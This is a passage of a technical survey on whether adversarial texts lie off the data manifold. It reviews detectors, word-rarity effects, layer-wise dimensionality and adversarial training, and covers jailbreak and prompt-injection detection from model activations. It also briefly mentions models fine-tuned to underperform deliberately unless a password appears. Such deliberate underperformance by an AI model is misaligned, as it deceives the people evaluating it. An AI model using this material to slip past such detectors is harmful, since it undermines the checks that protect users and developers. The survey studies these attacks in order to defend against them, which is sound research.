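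ADDMU, the detector that Yin and colleagues propose, measures how stable a prediction is. It runs the classifier repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and records how much the probabilities vary. It also masks random words and records how much confidence in the original prediction falls. It converts both scores to p-values by comparing them with the scores of clean texts, then combines the p-values. On the far-boundary texts in the table, its AUC was between 87.5% and 97.8%, higher than those of density and confidence in every row. Predictions on far-boundary texts are therefore still unusually unstable, but this instability does not measure distance from the manifold. The paper assumes the off-manifold conjecture without testing it.

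Some attacks may make the measured gap too small, because they change a text's true meaning. In one case, an attack changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen", which makes the review negative. Yin and colleagues asked people to relabel texts attacked with BAE, which uses BERT to propose replacement words. Among the short film reviews that ADDMU missed, people judged that 59.7% had changed sentiment, compared with 13.6% of those it caught. Texts whose sentiment has changed are not adversarial examples, and they may lie close to natural texts of their new class. BERT-Attack chooses words in a similar way, so Nguyen and Luu's adversarial group could also contain such texts, although their similarity limit should have excluded some of them.

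### Rare words

Adversarial texts could also look unusual because they contain rare words. Mozes and colleagues counted how often replaced words and their substitutes appeared in the training reviews. They report averages of the natural logarithms of these counts, so a difference of 2.5 means that the substitute is typically about 12 times rarer. These are their results for RoBERTa on IMDB:

| Method of substitution | Log frequency of replaced words | Log frequency of substitutes | Substitutes are rarer by a factor of about |
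|---|---|---|---|
| Random WordNet synonyms | 7.6 | 3.4 | 67 |
| PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 12 |
| Genetic search | 6.5 | 3.7 | 16 |

All three methods introduced rarer words, random swaps most of all. If Nguyen and Luu took their random synonyms from WordNet, their control probably contained at least as many rare words as the attacked reviews did. Rarity alone would then explain the result poorly, because the control's distances hardly changed. But Nguyen and Luu do not say where the synonyms came from, and a rare word may have more effect when it replaces one that the classifier relies on.

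The BAE results are also evidence against word rarity as the explanation. On IMDB with BERT, Yoo and colleagues compared their density detector with the frequency-based detector of Mozes and colleagues. The frequency detector's AUC was 90.8% for PWWS but only 70.9% for BAE, presumably because BAE substitutes words to which BERT assigns high probability, and these are seldom very rare. The density detector's AUC was 95.2% for PWWS and 96.9% for BAE. If density mostly reflected word frequency, its AUC should have fallen too. Awkward wording does not explain the result either, since GPT-2 perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, had an AUC of 67.3% for BAE.

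Rare words may still help to explain why some attacks succeed. The frequency-based detector replaces each rare word with a more common word of similar meaning, then checks whether the classifier's confidence in its original prediction falls. Mozes and colleagues found that these replacements raised RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB reviews attacked with PWWS from 41.0% to 75.4%, and changed its accuracy on clean reviews by only 0.2 points. But replacing the attacker's words could undo an attack even if their rarity did not contribute to its success.

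Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More* (not the paper of the same name on local dimensions), also looked at combinations of words. Changing "impressed" to "stunning" in a review introduced a more common word but created word pairs that never appeared in the training data. Across six attacks (not including BERT-Attack), three kinds of classifier and two datasets, 91% of the adversarial texts had a lower average word frequency than the originals, and 94% had a lower average word-pair frequency.

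Lu and colleagues also ran a partial control for frequency. For each IMDB test review, they made one version with random swaps that lowered the frequency and another with random swaps that raised it. A convolutional classifier was less confident of the correct label on the lower-frequency versions, but did about as well on the higher-frequency versions as on the originals. Rarer wording can therefore reduce a classifier's confidence in the correct label even when no attacker has chosen the words. They did not measure distances from a manifold, so the control doesn't show whether rarer wording also raises $d_G$.

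They then trained classifiers on synonym mixtures chosen to lower the frequency of word pairs. On IMDB, average accuracy under attack rose from 10.7% to 69.3%, about the same as the 68.2% from ordinary adversarial training, which uses the gradient of the loss. This is consistent with the idea that rare wording helps cause the errors, but training on any wide range of synonyms might improve accuracy too. Their main comparison doesn't include training on random synonym mixtures, which would help test that possibility.

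The published work on rare words concerns attacks and detectors in general, so applying it to Nguyen and Luu's test is again an inference. Rare wording could also be compatible with the conjecture, since a text full of word pairs that nobody uses may well have an embedding in a sparse region. In that case, the rare wording would be how the attack moves the text off the manifold.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

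Nguyen and Luu's test could be repeated with four other groups of texts, using the same generator and $d_G$. The interpretations in the table are inferences.

| Comparison group | If its distances are as large as those in the original test | If its distances are close to those of ordinary clean reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clean reviews with the same low confidence as attacked ones | Being borderline is enough to explain the result | The attack adds something beyond a borderline position |
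| Clean reviews that the classifier gets wrong | Natural errors also lie far out | Adversarial errors differ from natural ones |
| Far-boundary adversarial reviews | Attacked texts remain unusual after crossing the gap | The original distances came mostly from the gap |
| Harmless synonym swaps, matched to the attack in position and word frequency | Rare words in important places are enough | Rare words are not enough |

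The first two groups require no new attacks. BERT misclassifies about 8% of the 25,000 IMDB test reviews, or nearly 2,000. Many of these will also be borderline, so the comparison should match them to attacked reviews of similar confidence. Otherwise, large distances for natural errors could have the same cause as large distances for adversarial ones.

Researchers have studied natural errors separately from attacks. *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2022) is about finding inputs that a transformer gets wrong. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) reports that density-based scores work well in some cases for selective prediction, where a model declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. So some natural errors probably lie in sparse regions too. The clean test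 sets of Yoo and colleagues also contain misclassified texts, but the reported AUCs combine these with the correctly classified texts, which are much more numerous.

The far-boundary experiments on detectors come closest to the third control, but a stricter version would continue each attack until the model was as confident about the altered review as about a particular clean one. Matching only average confidence leaves the problem that affected Yin and colleagues' comparison.

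Mozes and colleagues restricted attacks to substitutes as common as the words they replaced. This made the attacks substantially less successful, which they attribute to the smaller choice of words. The attacks that still succeed would be useful for measuring $d_G$, because rarer individual words could not explain their distances, though rare word pairs still could.

One could also measure $d_G$ after each word swap in an attack. If the gap between the classes explains the result, $d_G$ should rise as the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls, peak near the boundary, and drop as the attack moves into the other class. If attacks leave the manifold in some other way, $d_G$ should stay high even when the classifier's confidence in the wrong label matches its usual confidence in the correct one.

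## Later evidence from text classifiers and large language models

In 2025, Dang and Ma fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, a dataset of short film reviews, and attacked the test reviews with TextFooler. They then compared the clean and adversarial embeddings without first estimating a manifold. The results led them to a strong hypothesis, that the two sets of embeddings lie on separate manifolds. Their defence based on this hypothesis, MC2F, raised accuracy under attack on all three of their datasets.

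### Distances between two clouds

The comparison used three statistics. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance the points of one cloud would have to move to match the other. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of points within each cloud with the similarity of points across the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is larger when two distributions overlap less. As a baseline, Dang and Ma randomly split the clean reviews of one class in half and compared the halves.

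| Comparison | MMD | Jensen-Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves of clean class 0 | 0.00068 | 0.00008 | 19.66 |
| Class 0, clean and attacked | 0.00353 | 0.00100 | 88.86 |
| Class 1, clean and attacked | 0.00183 | 0.00940 | 56.31 |
| All clean and all attacked | 0.00254 | 0.00096 | 30.76 |

Every distance between clean and attacked reviews is larger than the baseline. The rows for single classes presumably compare clean reviews with attacked versions of the same reviews, which would make a large distance almost certain. A successful attack on a negative review moves its embedding across the classifier's decision boundary, so that boundary separates the two groups whatever the shape of the manifold. A detector has the harder task of telling an attacked negative review from a clean positive one that gets the same label, and Dang and Ma don't report the distance between those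 two groups.

Pooling the classes avoids much of this problem, because the attack moves negative reviews towards the positive ones and positive reviews towards the negative ones. The pooled Wasserstein distance is lower than that of either class and only 1.6 times the baseline. MMD does not drop in the same way, so the classes swapping places may not fully explain the result. The baseline isn't ideal for the pooled row either, since it comes from one class. Two random halves of all the clean reviews would give a better baseline.

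The Jensen-Shannon figures are hard to reconcile with separate manifolds. This divergence is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 (1 if measured in bits) for distributions that do not overlap. If the pooled value of 0.00096 described the full embeddings, even the best possible detector would reach only about 52% accuracy on an equal mix of clean and attacked reviews. But in Yin and colleagues' experiments, a density detector had an AUC of 86.5% for the same attack on BERT and SST-2, so the value cannot describe the full embeddings. It probably comes from a coarse estimate, perhaps one that treats each coordinate separately.

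Dang and Ma also plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. The clouds of points shifted under PCA and formed visibly distinct clusters under two nonlinear methods, t-SNE and UMAP. PCA is the most trustworthy of the three because points that are apart in a linear projection must also be apart in the full space, while t-SNE and UMAP distort distances and can exaggerate gaps.

### Averages and individual texts

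The study's best-known figures are for local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), an estimate of how many dimensions the data fill around a point. The mean LID was 23.74 for clean reviews and 28.20 for attacked ones, and a t-test gave a p-value of about $9 \times 10^{-43}$. The averages almost certainly differ, but the p-value is a poor guide to how well a detector could classify individual texts.

Suppose both groups contain $n$ texts and have the same standard deviation $s$. If $m_a$ and $m_c$ are the mean LIDs of attacked and clean texts, the test statistic is

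$$t = \frac{m_a - m_c}{s\sqrt{2/n}} = d\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}, \qquad d = \frac{m_a - m_c}{s}.$$

The gap in standard deviations, $d$, determines how much the two groups overlap. The other factor depends only on how many texts the experimenter collected, so any gap, however small, gives a tiny p-value with enough texts.

Dang and Ma do not publish a standard deviation or an AUC, but both can be estimated from their p-value, which corresponds to a $t$ of about 13.7. If they used nearly all of the roughly 1,800 reviews in the SST-2 test set, $\sqrt{n/2}$ is 30. Then $d$, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, is about 0.46, and the standard deviation is about 10. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the AUC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal distribution below the point $x$ standard deviations above its mean. This gives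 an AUC of about 63%. A threshold that flagged 5% of clean reviews would catch about 12% of attacked ones.

With half as many reviews, the same p-value would imply an AUC of about 68%. With ten times as many reviews and the same overlap, the p-value would fall below $10^{-400}$, but the AUC would still be 63%.

The gap looks smaller within each class. The mean LID rose from 23.67 to 25.66 in class 0 and from 21.75 to 26.90 in class 1, and the same calculation gives AUCs of about 56% and 62%. As with the clean reviews, the pooled average for attacked reviews is higher than either class average, so some of the pooled gap may come from the change of neighbours.

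The results are evidence for the descriptive reading as a claim about averages, but they give little support to the idea that LID in a single vector can identify individual attacked texts. They also share the far-boundary problem of the 2022 test, because TextFooler stops once the label flips.

In 2022, Liu and colleagues built an LID detector that combines estimates from all 12 layers of BERT and is trained on both clean and attacked texts. They tested it on IMDB reviews and on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, with equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

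| Texts | Changed characters | Swapped words | Rephrased by translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 91.4% | 84.1% | 90.9% |
| MultiNLI | 73.3% | 58.5% | 61.5% |

The average accuracy is about 77%. Liu and colleagues contrast this with image classifiers, where LID detectors mostly reached near or above 90%. Word swaps, the attacks that the text version of the conjecture is about, were the hardest to detect on both datasets.

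The MultiNLI results may be low because the dataset's test pairs come from different sources than its training pairs, so even clean test texts may lie away from the region that the training data fill. Liu and colleagues suggest that their detectors are sensitive to such differences. If so, ordinary unfamiliar texts can make attacked texts harder to detect.

Another of their results suggests that these reviews are adversarial for a particular model more than for text classifiers in general. They fine-tuned a second BERT with a different random seed, and it correctly classified 70% of the word-swapped IMDB reviews that had fooled the first. Similarly, their other detector, which uses the distance to the nearest training text, had an accuracy of 75% for word swaps on IMDB with BERT's embeddings and between 60% and 69% with those of three other models. If the altered wording were simply unnatural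 English, one might expect it to stand out about equally in every model's embeddings.

### Filling in masked words

A masked language model such as BERT or RoBERTa learns by predicting hidden words in ordinary text. It can serve as a rough projection that works on words instead of vectors. When a word is hidden, the model replaces it with one that people would plausibly write there. The result is always text, whereas projecting an embedding may produce a vector that doesn't correspond to any text.

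Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, turned this into a detector called MLMD. It works as follows:

1. Hide each of the $n$ words in turn, which gives $n$ texts with one gap each.
2. Have RoBERTa propose its three best words for every gap, which gives $3n$ complete texts.
3. Run the classifier on all of them, and compute the share that keep the original text's predicted label.
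4. Flag the text as adversarial if this share is below a threshold.

If $u_{ij}$ is the text with the $j$-th proposal in the $i$-th gap, and $f$ gives the classifier's label, the score is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{3n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \mathbb{1}\left[f(u_{ij}) = f(x)\right].$$

A 20-word review thus gets a score from 60 variants. Zhang and colleagues reason that a natural text is already on the manifold, so refilling a word hardly changes it. They expect that refilling words in an adversarial text should return it to the manifold and often restore its correct label.

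The tests of MLMD covered three datasets, four classifiers and four attacks, with 500 clean and 500 attacked texts for each combination. The best detection accuracies were 98.4% on news items, 96.7% on IMDB and 90.1% on SST-2. The table shows results for MLMD and WDR with BERT as the classifier, averaged over the four attacks. WDR is an earlier detector that hides words and measures the effect on the classifier's output, without filling in the hidden words.

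| Texts | WDR | MLMD |
|---|---|---|
| News items (AG News) | 94.5% | 95.8% |
| IMDB | 94.0% | 94.5% |
| Short reviews (SST-2) | 77.2% | 85.5% |

Filling in the hidden words seems to help much only for the short reviews. Zhang and colleagues also removed this step from MLMD, and average accuracy on news items with BERT fell from 95.8% to 92.8%. They take the loss as confirmation that the language model projects texts with hidden words back onto the manifold. But the loss is small, and most of the detector's accuracy comes from hiding words, which by their own account moves a text away from the manifold.

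A more modest explanation is that filling the gap repairs the damage masking does. A gap damages a 20-word review more than a long one, and hiding an important word in a clean review may change the classifier's label and trigger a false alarm. Consistent with this, *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* found that adding the filling step to GRADMASK, a detector that hides several words at once, raised average accuracy on news items from 78% to 85% with a convolutional classifier. With BERT, the gain was only 1.5 points.

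The projection account does get some support from a comparison of language models. RoBERTa was trained on much more text than BERT, so it should model natural text better. Zhang and colleagues tested both as fillers against TextFooler, and RoBERTa gave higher accuracy in all 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, typically by about 1.4 points. A difference of that size could be due to chance in a single test of 1,000 texts, but chance is unlikely to explain a gain in all 12.

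The score measures how often the label changes when one word changes, not how far the text is from the manifold. An adversarial text would score low even if it were natural. A word-substitution attack stops once the label flips, so undoing the last swap must restore the correct label. If that swap replaced "funny" with "laughable", hiding "laughable" gives RoBERTa a good chance of proposing a positive word. The label of a clean text seldom depends on a single word. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high detection rates for TextFooler to texts that lie close to the decision boundary.

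The 2025 paper also found that the signal is concentrated in a few words. In news items attacked with TextFooler, for at least 70% of the words, at most one of the three proposed replacements changed the label. The paper's improved detector, GradMLMD, therefore hides only the 30% of words with the largest gradients, to which the classifier's output is most sensitive. In 43 of 48 combinations, its F1 was at most half a point lower than MLMD's. This result is more likely if the detector finds the swapped words than if it needs to compare the whole text with natural writing.

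### Prompts to large language models

Studies of large language models mostly concern two other kinds of input. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse, and a prompt injection is an instruction placed in material the model reads, such as a retrieved document. Researchers call both "adversarial", but neither is a small change that preserves a text's meaning. There is usually no original prompt with the same meaning and a known correct label, so researchers can't measure how far the attack is from an original.

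These studies compare adversarial prompts with harmless ones that are unrelated or only partly related. The two groups may therefore differ in subject, length and style, whether or not the adversarial prompts lie off the manifold. Many jailbreaks are also fluent prose written by people, so they count as natural text by any ordinary definition. The results bear only indirectly on the off-manifold conjecture. They concern whether harmful or manipulative inputs have unusual embeddings, which could be true even if word-substitution attacks stayed on the manifold.

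In *CurvaLID*, an earlier version of *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection*, Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured LID for 1,200 harmless prompts from four datasets and 1,319 adversarial prompts from four others. Word-level LID averaged around 10 for most datasets of either kind, but it varied widely within some of them, with a standard deviation above 200 in one. Removing punctuation and common words such as articles reduced the largest standard deviation to 2.26, but the LID values of harmless and adversarial prompts still overlapped too much to tell the two kinds apart.

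This failure provides little evidence about the conjecture, because word-level LID describes how the words within one prompt lie relative to each other, without comparing them to natural text from outside the prompt.

Their second version treats each whole prompt as a point. A small convolutional network learned to tell which of the four harmless datasets a prompt came from, and the vector from its second-to-last layer represented the prompt. If $\mu_k$ is the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours and $w_k$ the distance to the farthest of them, the measure is

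$$\mathrm{PromptLID} = \frac{k\,\mu_k}{w_k - \mu_k}.$$

The average was 3.5 for harmless prompts and 19.5 for adversarial ones. The usual estimate of this type has no factor of $k$ in front, so if the printed formula is right, neither number is a dimension in the ordinary sense. The extra factor doesn't affect the ratio between them, about 5.5, if $k$ was the same for both.

The meaning of the ratio is less clear, because it describes the geometry of the small network, not of any large language model. That network was trained to gather the four harmless datasets into compact groups, which lowers their LID, and its training data did not include the adversarial datasets. A fifth harmless dataset, also left out of training, might fall between the groups and have a high LID too, so measuring one would be an easy control.

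A classifier that combined PromptLID with a measure of how sharply the direction changes from one word's vector to the next detected every adversarial prompt in the main test and misclassified 1.6% of the harmless ones. It was trained on adversarial prompts from the same datasets. Outlier detectors trained only on harmless prompts, a setup closer to what the conjecture calls for, were about 90% accurate.

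### Higher local dimension and simpler topology

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) studied the activations of six large language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Each data point is the activation vector of a prompt's last token at one layer. The paper mainly compared clean inputs with inputs that contained an injected instruction. The researchers also fine-tuned two models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, but this alters the model and is even further from an adversarial example than an injected instruction is.

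They used persistent homology, which describes the shape of a cloud of points by joining all pairs within some distance $\epsilon$ of each other and letting $\epsilon$ grow. For example, four points at the corners of a square with sides of 1 are separate pieces while $\epsilon$ is below 1. At 1, the sides join them into one piece, a loop around a hole. At about 1.41, the diagonals join too, and the loop disappears because triangles now fill the hole. Persistent homology records the distance at which each piece merges with another and the distances at which each loop appears and disappears.

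Adversarial inputs generally gave clouds whose pieces merged at larger distances, so the points were more spread out. These clouds also tended to have fewer loops, which formed at larger distances and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this "topological compression". However, part of the pattern reversed at layer 32 in two models, and in the 70-billion-parameter model the number of loops rose at some layers and fell at others.

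Summaries of these shapes separated clean from adversarial inputs with 100% accuracy in every model, but only for sets of 4,096 prompts, not for single prompts. Averaging over 4,096 points cuts random variation by a factor of 64, which makes even a slight difference between two populations easy to detect, as in the t-test. The researchers drew 64 sets of each kind from about 62,000 examples, so the sets must have shared many prompts, including across the split between training and test data.

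Single prompts could also be separated with a simpler method, a linear classifier applied directly to the activations of Mistral 7B. It was at least 99.5% accurate at each of the five layers tested. This is strong evidence that injected instructions detectably change a model's activations, which is unsurprising because the adversarial inputs contain a request that the clean ones lack.

Persistent homology also cannot show whether adversarial inputs have left the manifold. It uses only the distances between points in the same cloud, so moving the whole adversarial cloud elsewhere in the space would not change the result. Two clouds with different shapes could also lie on the same surface if one covered it more sparsely. The spread could simply reflect greater variety, because the injected tasks come from several benchmarks.

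A simpler shape is compatible with a higher LID, because LID describes the immediate surroundings of each point, while the number of loops describes the arrangement of the whole cloud. If clean embeddings lay on 100 small, separate circles and adversarial embeddings filled a single solid ring, like a doughnut, the clean cloud would have 100 loops but a local dimension of one, since the data around each point would extend along a curve. The adversarial cloud would have one loop but a local dimension of three.

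Fay and colleagues' own data point the same way. For each prompt they found the nearest neighbours and computed the variances $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$ of those neighbours along their principal directions. The local dispersion ratio is

$$\mathrm{LDR} = \frac{\lambda_2 + \lambda_3 + \cdots}{\lambda_1}.$$

A higher ratio means that the neighbours spread more evenly over several directions. For example, variances of 4, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 0.5, and variances of 2, 2 and 2 give a ratio of 2. In the middle layers, the ratio was higher for prompts with an injected instruction than for clean prompts, whether the model followed the instruction or ignored it. The same data can therefore have more local directions and fewer loops.

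Attacks that the model refused were the exception and lay in a region of low dispersion. So not all adversarial prompts have a high local dimension, even within one kind of attack, and the dimension may partly depend on how the model is about to respond. The dispersion ratio also differs from LID, though both tend to rise when neighbouring points spread in more directions.

The studies that found higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) used different inputs and vectors from the topological studies, so their results cannot strictly contradict each other. A direct test would compute LID, the number of loops and the distance from clean data on the same activations, and compare every group against the same clean prompts.

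### Overlap with harmless inputs

Two papers from 2026 found that adversarial prompts are not always separate from harmless ones. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, used PCA to reduce Llama-3.1-8B's representations of seven families of jailbreaks to three dimensions and plotted them. The families occupied different regions, and some overlapped with harmless prompts, including those from XSTest, a benchmark of requests that sound dangerous but aren't. XSTest is a useful comparison because its prompts use roughly the same alarming vocabulary as harmful ones.

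Overlap in such a plot is weaker evidence than separation would be, because the jailbreaks might be just as distinct in the thousands of dimensions that the plot leaves out. Two sheets of paper, one held above the other, overlap completely when seen from above. The researchers warn against drawing firm conclusions from the pictures alone, but the different locations count against the idea that jailbreaks share one region off the manifold.

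In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) compared text with images in models that accept both. Their detector finds an input's nearest neighbours among stored activations of about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples, and scores the input by the share of those neighbours that are malicious. It combines these scores over a range of layers. The table gives F1 for jailbreaks and prompt injections together. The researchers tuned only the threshold for each model in the first two columns of results, and all the settings in the last two.

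| Model | Text, threshold tuned | Images, threshold tuned | Text, all tuned | Images, all tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 73% | 99% | 79% | 96% |
| Gemma-4 | 79% | 98% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemma-3 | 86% | 71% | 85% | 83% |
| SmolVLM2 | 32% | 37% | 57% | 44% |

In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-4, malicious texts were clearly harder to tell from harmless texts than malicious images were from harmless images. This suggests that malicious and harmless inputs overlap more in text, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' LID detector being less accurate on text than similar detectors are on images. The opposite was true in Gemma-3, and in SmolVLM2 which type was harder to tell apart depended on the tuning.

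F1 is also an unreliable measure of overlap because it depends on the threshold. For images in Phi-3.5, the detector's F1 was 50% with a threshold shared between models and 99% with a threshold set for Phi-3.5 alone, although the activations and neighbours were the same. Comparing AUCs would avoid this problem.

The test data may also favour images. Some of the harmless texts were paired with prompt injections from the same collection, so the detector had to make fine distinctions. The harmless images came from visual question-answering benchmarks, while many of the malicious ones were pictures of written instructions, which probably look quite different. These pictures were not made with the tiny pixel changes studied in the image literature, so the results can't show whether adversarial examples in the strict sense leave the manifold less clearly in text than in images.

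The detector also relies on how many of an input's neighbours are malicious, while the conjecture is about whether the input lies off the data manifold. A new input can have many malicious neighbours and still lie in a dense region of known prompts, and an input far from everything stored may still have mostly harmless neighbours. A fairer test of overlap would present the same requests as text and as images, pair each with an equally similar harmless version, and measure how far both versions lie from harmless inputs that the detector has not stored.

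## Why the answer depends on the layer and the kind of model

Nguyen and Luu measured distances only in the final layer of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues examined every layer in three kinds of network and found opposite patterns. The three kinds were image classifiers, encoder language models (BERT and RoBERTa) and decoder language models (such as Llama 2). In an encoder, each token's vector draws on the whole text, while a decoder writes text one token at a time and each token's vector draws only on the tokens before it. The researchers first posted the work in May 2024 as *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* and published a revised version in 2025 as *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*.

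One version of the manifold conjecture holds that training with off-manifold adversarial examples makes a network more robust, while training with on-manifold ones improves its accuracy on clean inputs. Stutz and colleagues' image experiments support the second claim, since training with on-manifold examples reduced test error.

### Adversarial examples at each layer

The estimated manifold at each layer is the flat surface spanned by the top principal directions of that layer's embeddings of the clean training data. An adversarial input's projection error at a layer is the distance from its embedding to that surface.

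Altinisik and colleagues also estimate each layer's intrinsic dimension $I_l$ with TwoNN, which uses the ratio $\mu$ of each point's distances to its second and first nearest neighbours. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) sets out a common way to do the fit. If $F(\mu)$ is the share of points with a ratio of at most $\mu$, then

$$-\log(1 - F(\mu)) = I_l \log \mu,$$

so the dimension is the slope of a straight line through the origin. Half of the ratios should lie below 1.15 if the dimension is 5, and below 1.035 if it is 20. The fit leaves out the largest 10% of ratios, which would otherwise have too much influence.

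Altinisik and colleagues divide $I_l$ by the layer's number of coordinates, $d_l$. They hypothesize that adversarial examples tend to lie off the manifold in layers where this normalized dimension is low. This resembles Haldar and colleagues' theorem that a gap between the manifold's dimension and the number of coordinates makes small networks vulnerable to off-manifold changes.

| Models | Vector | Clean data | Attack | Projection error | Normalized dimension |
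|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, RoBERTa | CLS | News items, film and Yelp reviews | TextFooler | Rises with depth | Falls |
| ViT, DeiT (image transformers) | CLS | CIFAR-10 | PGD on pixels | Peaks early, lower at the end | Rises |
| VGG-13 (convolutional) | Layer output | CIFAR-10 | PGD on pixels | Highest in the first layer | Rises |
| Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral | Last token | HelpSteer prompts | GCG suffixes | High early, lower at the end | Rises |

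GCG uses gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. All the attacks in the table therefore produce real inputs, and every vector measured for a language model comes from a real text. Only the training method described below uses vectors altered directly by gradient steps, which may not match any text.

This result agrees with the 2022 test for the last layer of BERT and RoBERTa, though it uses a different attack and measure. It may also avoid one weakness of that test, the gap between the classes. Fine-tuning drives the positive and negative clusters apart, so the top principal direction probably runs along the line joining them. A review that stops in the gap lies near that line, so being in the gap would not by itself give it a large projection error.

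### Two facts about adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for the most damaging small change to each training input and adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to withstand it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x + \delta), y)\right]$$

Adversarial training makes image classifiers much more robust but lowers their clean accuracy, typically by about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, according to *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019). In encoder language models, where the perturbations are applied to the token embeddings, it usually adds less robustness and lowers clean accuracy little or not at all.

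Altinisik and colleagues explain both facts by which layer's input is perturbed. Ordinary adversarial training perturbs the input to the first layer. In the early layers of an image classifier, adversarial examples lie far off the manifold, so training on them makes the network robust to them but also makes it fit inputs that never occur naturally. In the early layers of BERT, adversarial examples lie near the manifold and act more like extra training data.

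An earlier study by some of the same researchers complicates the contrast. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) used several methods to train BERT on two sets of film reviews, IMDB and the shorter MR. The table gives clean accuracy and the average success rate of four word-substitution attacks. A lower success rate means the model is more robust.

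| Training | Clean, IMDB | Clean, MR | Attack success, IMDB | Attack success, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.5% | 85.3% | 63.8% | 62.0% |
| PGD on embeddings | 93.8% | 86.6% | 66.2% | 60.5% |
| Word substitutions (three methods) | 92.6–92.7% | 83.6–84.6% | 49.2–59.5% | 56.1–57.2% |
| Translation into another language and back | 93.4% | 85.0% | 41.6% | 56.5% |

BERT trained on word substitutions became more robust but less accurate on clean inputs, the same pattern seen with images. The difference between images and text therefore doesn't fully explain the contrast. The size of the perturbation may matter too. The embedding perturbations had a maximum length of only 0.003, which could be why they added so little robustness.

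The word-substitution rows also don't fit the layer explanation well. The later study found that texts altered by word swaps lie near the manifold in BERT's early layers, so training on them should have raised clean accuracy. The 2022 paper suggests that some swaps change a text's meaning, which would make its original label wrong. This explanation is plausible but unrelated to dimension.

In *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022) offer the rival explanation that adversarial training works better for language because text is discrete. They tested this by making images discrete, using a generative network to replace each patch of a photograph with the closest entry in a learned vocabulary of "visual words". They then took a gradient step that raised the classifier's loss, converted the result back into visual words, and trained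 on the reconstructed image. This raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 76.5%, and its accuracy under a one-step attack from 12.2% to 30.7%.

An image classifier can therefore improve in both clean accuracy and robustness without any change to its architecture, although a one-step attack is a weak test of robustness. The discretized images also produced network statistics closer to those of clean images than ordinary adversarial images did. This fits the claim that on-manifold examples help clean accuracy, but the deciding factor would be the kind of training example, not the layers' dimensions. Discreteness alone doesn't explain the BERT results well, because discrete changes lowered BERT's clean accuracy and continuous ones raised it.

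### Training at the layer of lowest dimension

If low normalized dimension marks the layers where adversarial examples leave the manifold, perturbing such a layer should give the most robustness. Altinisik and colleagues built a training method on this idea, SMAAT (scalable manifold-aware adversarial training). It finds the layer $l^*$ with the lowest normalized dimension and perturbs the vector there:

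$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_{>l^*}(f_{\le l^*}(x) + \delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $f_{\le l^*}$ is the network up to layer $l^*$, and $f_{>l^*}$ is the rest. For image classifiers and decoders, $l^*$ is the first layer, so little changes. For BERT and RoBERTa, it is the last layer, so the method freezes everything below the classifier, perturbs the CLS vector with five PGD steps, and retrains only the classifier.

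The table compares SMAAT with standard training and with FreeLB++, which perturbs the first layer. Each figure comes from 1,000 test texts, and accuracy under attack is an average over PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack.

| Model and texts | Clean: standard | Clean: FreeLB++ | Clean: SMAAT | Attacked: standard | Attacked: FreeLB++ | Attacked: SMAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 94.5% | 95.1% | 94.6% | 34.2% | 47.1% | 73.5% |
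| BERT, IMDB | 92.2% | 93.2% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 32.6% | 67.4% |
| BERT, Yelp | 97.0% | 95.6% | 97.0% | 8.0% | 10.6% | 75.9% |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 94.7% | 95.6% | 94.6% | 30.5% | 55.8% | 76.9% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.5% | 3.8% | 18.1% | 72.9% |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | 97.9% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 15.7% | 39.9% | 82.6% |

The gains under attack are very large. In a separate experiment with BERT on Yelp reviews, robustness against TextFooler rose as the team moved the perturbation from lower layers to higher ones. Their theory predicts that last-layer training should fail on an image transformer and on Llama 2, and when they tried it, it did only about as well as standard training. This is the best evidence for their account, because the prediction could easily have been wrong.

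The claim about clean accuracy has much weaker support. FreeLB++ raised clean accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points in four rows and lowered it by about a point in the two Yelp rows, but each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 points. If off-manifold examples harm clean accuracy, last-layer training should also have lowered it. It hardly did, and clean accuracy stayed about the same across layers in the Yelp experiment.

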